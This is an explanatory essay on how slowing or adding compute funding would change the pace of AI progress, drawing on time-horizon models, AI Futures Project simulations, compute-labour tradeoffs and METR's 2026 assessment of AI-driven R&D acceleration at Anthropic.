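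They measured progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the time horizon at 50% success on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

### Why halving compute growth would halve progress

In the model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, is proportional to X^λ / A^β, where X is experiment compute. λ sets how much more compute speeds up progress, and β sets how much harder each advance makes the next one to find. If X stopped growing, A would keep rising, but more and more slowly. A can grow at a steady rate only if X^λ grows as fast as A^β, so A's steady growth rate is λ/β times X's.

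If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute (training compute times A) grows at g(1 + λ/β). Whitfill and colleagues inferred that time horizon rises as a fixed power γ of effective compute, because both compute and time horizon had grown steadily for years. Time horizon therefore grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g. Only g depends on funding, and halving g halves this growth rate, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

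Under the same equations, a one-off increase in R&D compute saves more time than under the earlier formula. If compute doubles and then grows at its old rate, progress eventually gets ahead by as long as compute normally takes to double. When compute grows 4x a year, that lead is six months, compared with three if algorithms improve at a fixed pace. The other three months build up gradually, as the extra experiments lead to better algorithms.

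To test whether time horizon grows as a fixed power of training compute, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share algorithms but differ in training compute, so a log-log plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line with the same slope for each family. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta had trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

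The check supports only the link between training compute and time horizon. It can't show that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, the assumption that makes the estimated delay from a slowdown so long. Whitfill and colleagues didn't consider evidence from two model families decisive, and they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

The projection uses OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the wait falls in the years of slow growth.

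Both inputs are now out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, up from roughly 3x before 2024. At the old pace, they would have grown roughly a hundredfold between 2025 and 2029, reaching one-month tasks. At 10x a year, that growth takes two years, so AI would reach one-month tasks before the slowdown began. However, the analysis forecast that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of compute spending. The spending forecasts date from 2025, and later work by You found that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year.

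Whitfill and colleagues also sketched a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. If compute growth halves while the workforce keeps growing as before, progress falls by less than half. A chip shortage would resemble this case. If growth in compute and the workforce slows together, the original result holds. This is closer to what a funding shortage would do, since the same investors pay for chips and salaries.

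### Slower growth and a smaller stock

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model in which labour and experiment compute combine into research effort. Ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort, an elasticity of 0.4. One of the model's milestones is Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In one experiment with the model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it in 2029 delayed the milestone by only about a year, because the company would already have most of the compute it was going to use.

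Another simulation with a version of this model cut a company's R&D compute tenfold across training, experiments and AI researchers. This made progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. To reach any given capability, the company needs better algorithms to make up for its smaller training budget, but it has less compute to find them with. The slowdown would range from 2.5-fold, which is the loss of research effort alone, if better algorithms were very easy to find, to the full tenfold if they were nearly impossible to find.

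The simulation gives a sixfold slowdown, while a tenfold change in spending makes a difference of only 11 months at 12x annual growth in effective compute, because the two estimates assume different things about what happens after the cut. The simulation froze compute in both the full-sized and the reduced company, so the smaller one never caught up and took six years to make the progress the larger one made in one. If the smaller company's compute instead grew 4x a year, it would return to its old level after 20 months, and the delay would stop growing at around that length. A cut in the growth rate causes almost no delay in the first months, but the delay builds up for as long as the slower growth lasts.

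None of these results can simply be reversed to estimate the effect of added funding. Suppose AGI is four years away and progress is proportional to compute growth. Halving the growth adds four years, but doubling it saves only two, and no amount of money can save more than four. Adding compute also takes longer than removing it. A company can switch off nine tenths of its chips overnight, but it can't install ten times as many until the chips and data centres have been built. Even then, the elasticity of 0.4 means that ten times the experiment compute would speed up research by much less than tenfold, and the gain would shrink as the easier ideas ran out.

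### Can AI labour replace compute?

All of this depends on compute remaining the main limit. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, research labour could grow enormously. The dispute is over how much that labour would achieve with a fixed number of chips, a question Tom Davidson examined in a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought. On the pessimistic view, labour and compute are complements, so a vast AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for experiments to finish.

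Economists often describe this with the formula (½L^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labour, X is experiment compute and the two count equally at the start. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, extra labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The ceiling is less than sixfold at ρ = −0.4 and 32-fold at ρ = −0.2, and it disappears as ρ approaches zero. Davidson thought the ceiling would probably matter only late in the process, because capable AI researchers could choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

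Company data haven't settled the value of ρ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, compute and labour could replace each other, but they became complements when the model allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to learn about frontier models. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models, and Davidson and the pessimists disagree about this.

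Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find further improvements, but improvements also get harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating if, on net, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the amount of improvement made each year by more than 1%. They estimated that sustained acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggested a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, though the figure had been rising.

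Below that threshold, progress would slow down if compute stopped growing, so the pace still depends largely on funding. Above it, progress would speed up even with a frozen budget, and extra money would be useful mainly for reaching the threshold sooner. The gap between 9% and 15% is too small to rely on. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham called the calibration "very loose". They considered several possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

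### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders their first detailed look at how this was going inside a leading company. METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

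METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks, the same article notes, put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including the latest of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

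Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. This included their analysis of bottlenecks, which would bear directly on whether compute still limits research. METR takes no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so it had no obvious financial reason to flatter Anthropic. But the 80% was a guess even for people who had seen the evidence Anthropic removed.

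If the assessment is right, capability growth almost doubled while the growth of training compute did not speed up, which is inconsistent with strict proportionality between the two. Whitfill and colleagues limited their result to the period in which compute, rather than labour, is the main constraint, and Anthropic may have been leaving that period in 2026.

However, training compute is only part of R&D compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose software progress is running at 2.5 times its old pace. If research compute stayed on trend, AI must have multiplied researchers'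 labour by 5.3. If research compute also rose to 2.5 times its trend, AI need only have multiplied labour by 2.5. On this reasoning, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

This argument from incentives doesn't establish how much compute Anthropic moved into research. And if Anthropic bought more compute because its AI researchers could make good use of it, the acceleration depended on both the AI systems and the money, so dividing it between them by percentage doesn't show what would have happened with a smaller budget. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and running AI for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on compute allocation and on how much of the R&D AI performs, which would be a start.

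### Buying research labour

Even on Tadepalli's account, AI is doing a lot of research work, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimated how much. If overall progress doubles without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to that improvement, labour must have grown by the square of that factor, to between four and nine times the old amount. Improvements also get harder to find once the easy ones have been found, so sustaining the pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

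These figures are much higher than Thomas Kwa's estimate from July, four months earlier. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued that an eightfold rise in the code merged by each Anthropic contributor implied an individual speedup of more than two. The labour needed is far less than Cotra's tenfold figure if AI accounts for only half of the acceleration, or if the true speedup is 1.4.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Money had always been a poor way to get research labour quickly, because few people have the skills and large teams are hard to coordinate. Many AGI-09 respondents doubted that massive funding would speed AGI for much the same reason. A company can now turn money into research labour by running more AI systems for longer, so the same purchase of chips can provide both the AI researchers and the computing power for their experiments.

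AI researchers could raise the return on funding considerably. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the compute for experiments while the human workforce stays the same speeds up software progress by 37%. If AI did all the research and its labour doubled along with the compute, software progress would be twice as fast. The real effect today is between the two. Many copies working in parallel will repeat some of each other's work, and Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. While people still have to choose the direction and judge the results, their time limits how much AI labour is worth buying.

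### The forecast in November 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it entirely than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is at least as demanding as AGI as defined here. Less than three months earlier, the one among them who expected the earliest dates had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

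METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these results rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Tadepalli's objection would also lower the 1.7 estimate.

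The new dates also weaken the results of the project's own compute experiments. In the original experiment, halting compute growth at the start of 2027 caused a nine-year delay, but Automated Coder was then expected in 2030. If that milestone is now only months away, the same halt would probably cause a much shorter delay, as the 2029 halt did in that experiment.

Added funding also has less time to work. On the November forecast, AGI has roughly even odds of arriving within about 13 months, and a new data centre takes one to two years to build. Money committed now could help within those 13 months only by renting existing machines, mostly at the expense of other users. If AGI takes until the 2030s, the same money could pay for new chips and the AI researchers that run on them.
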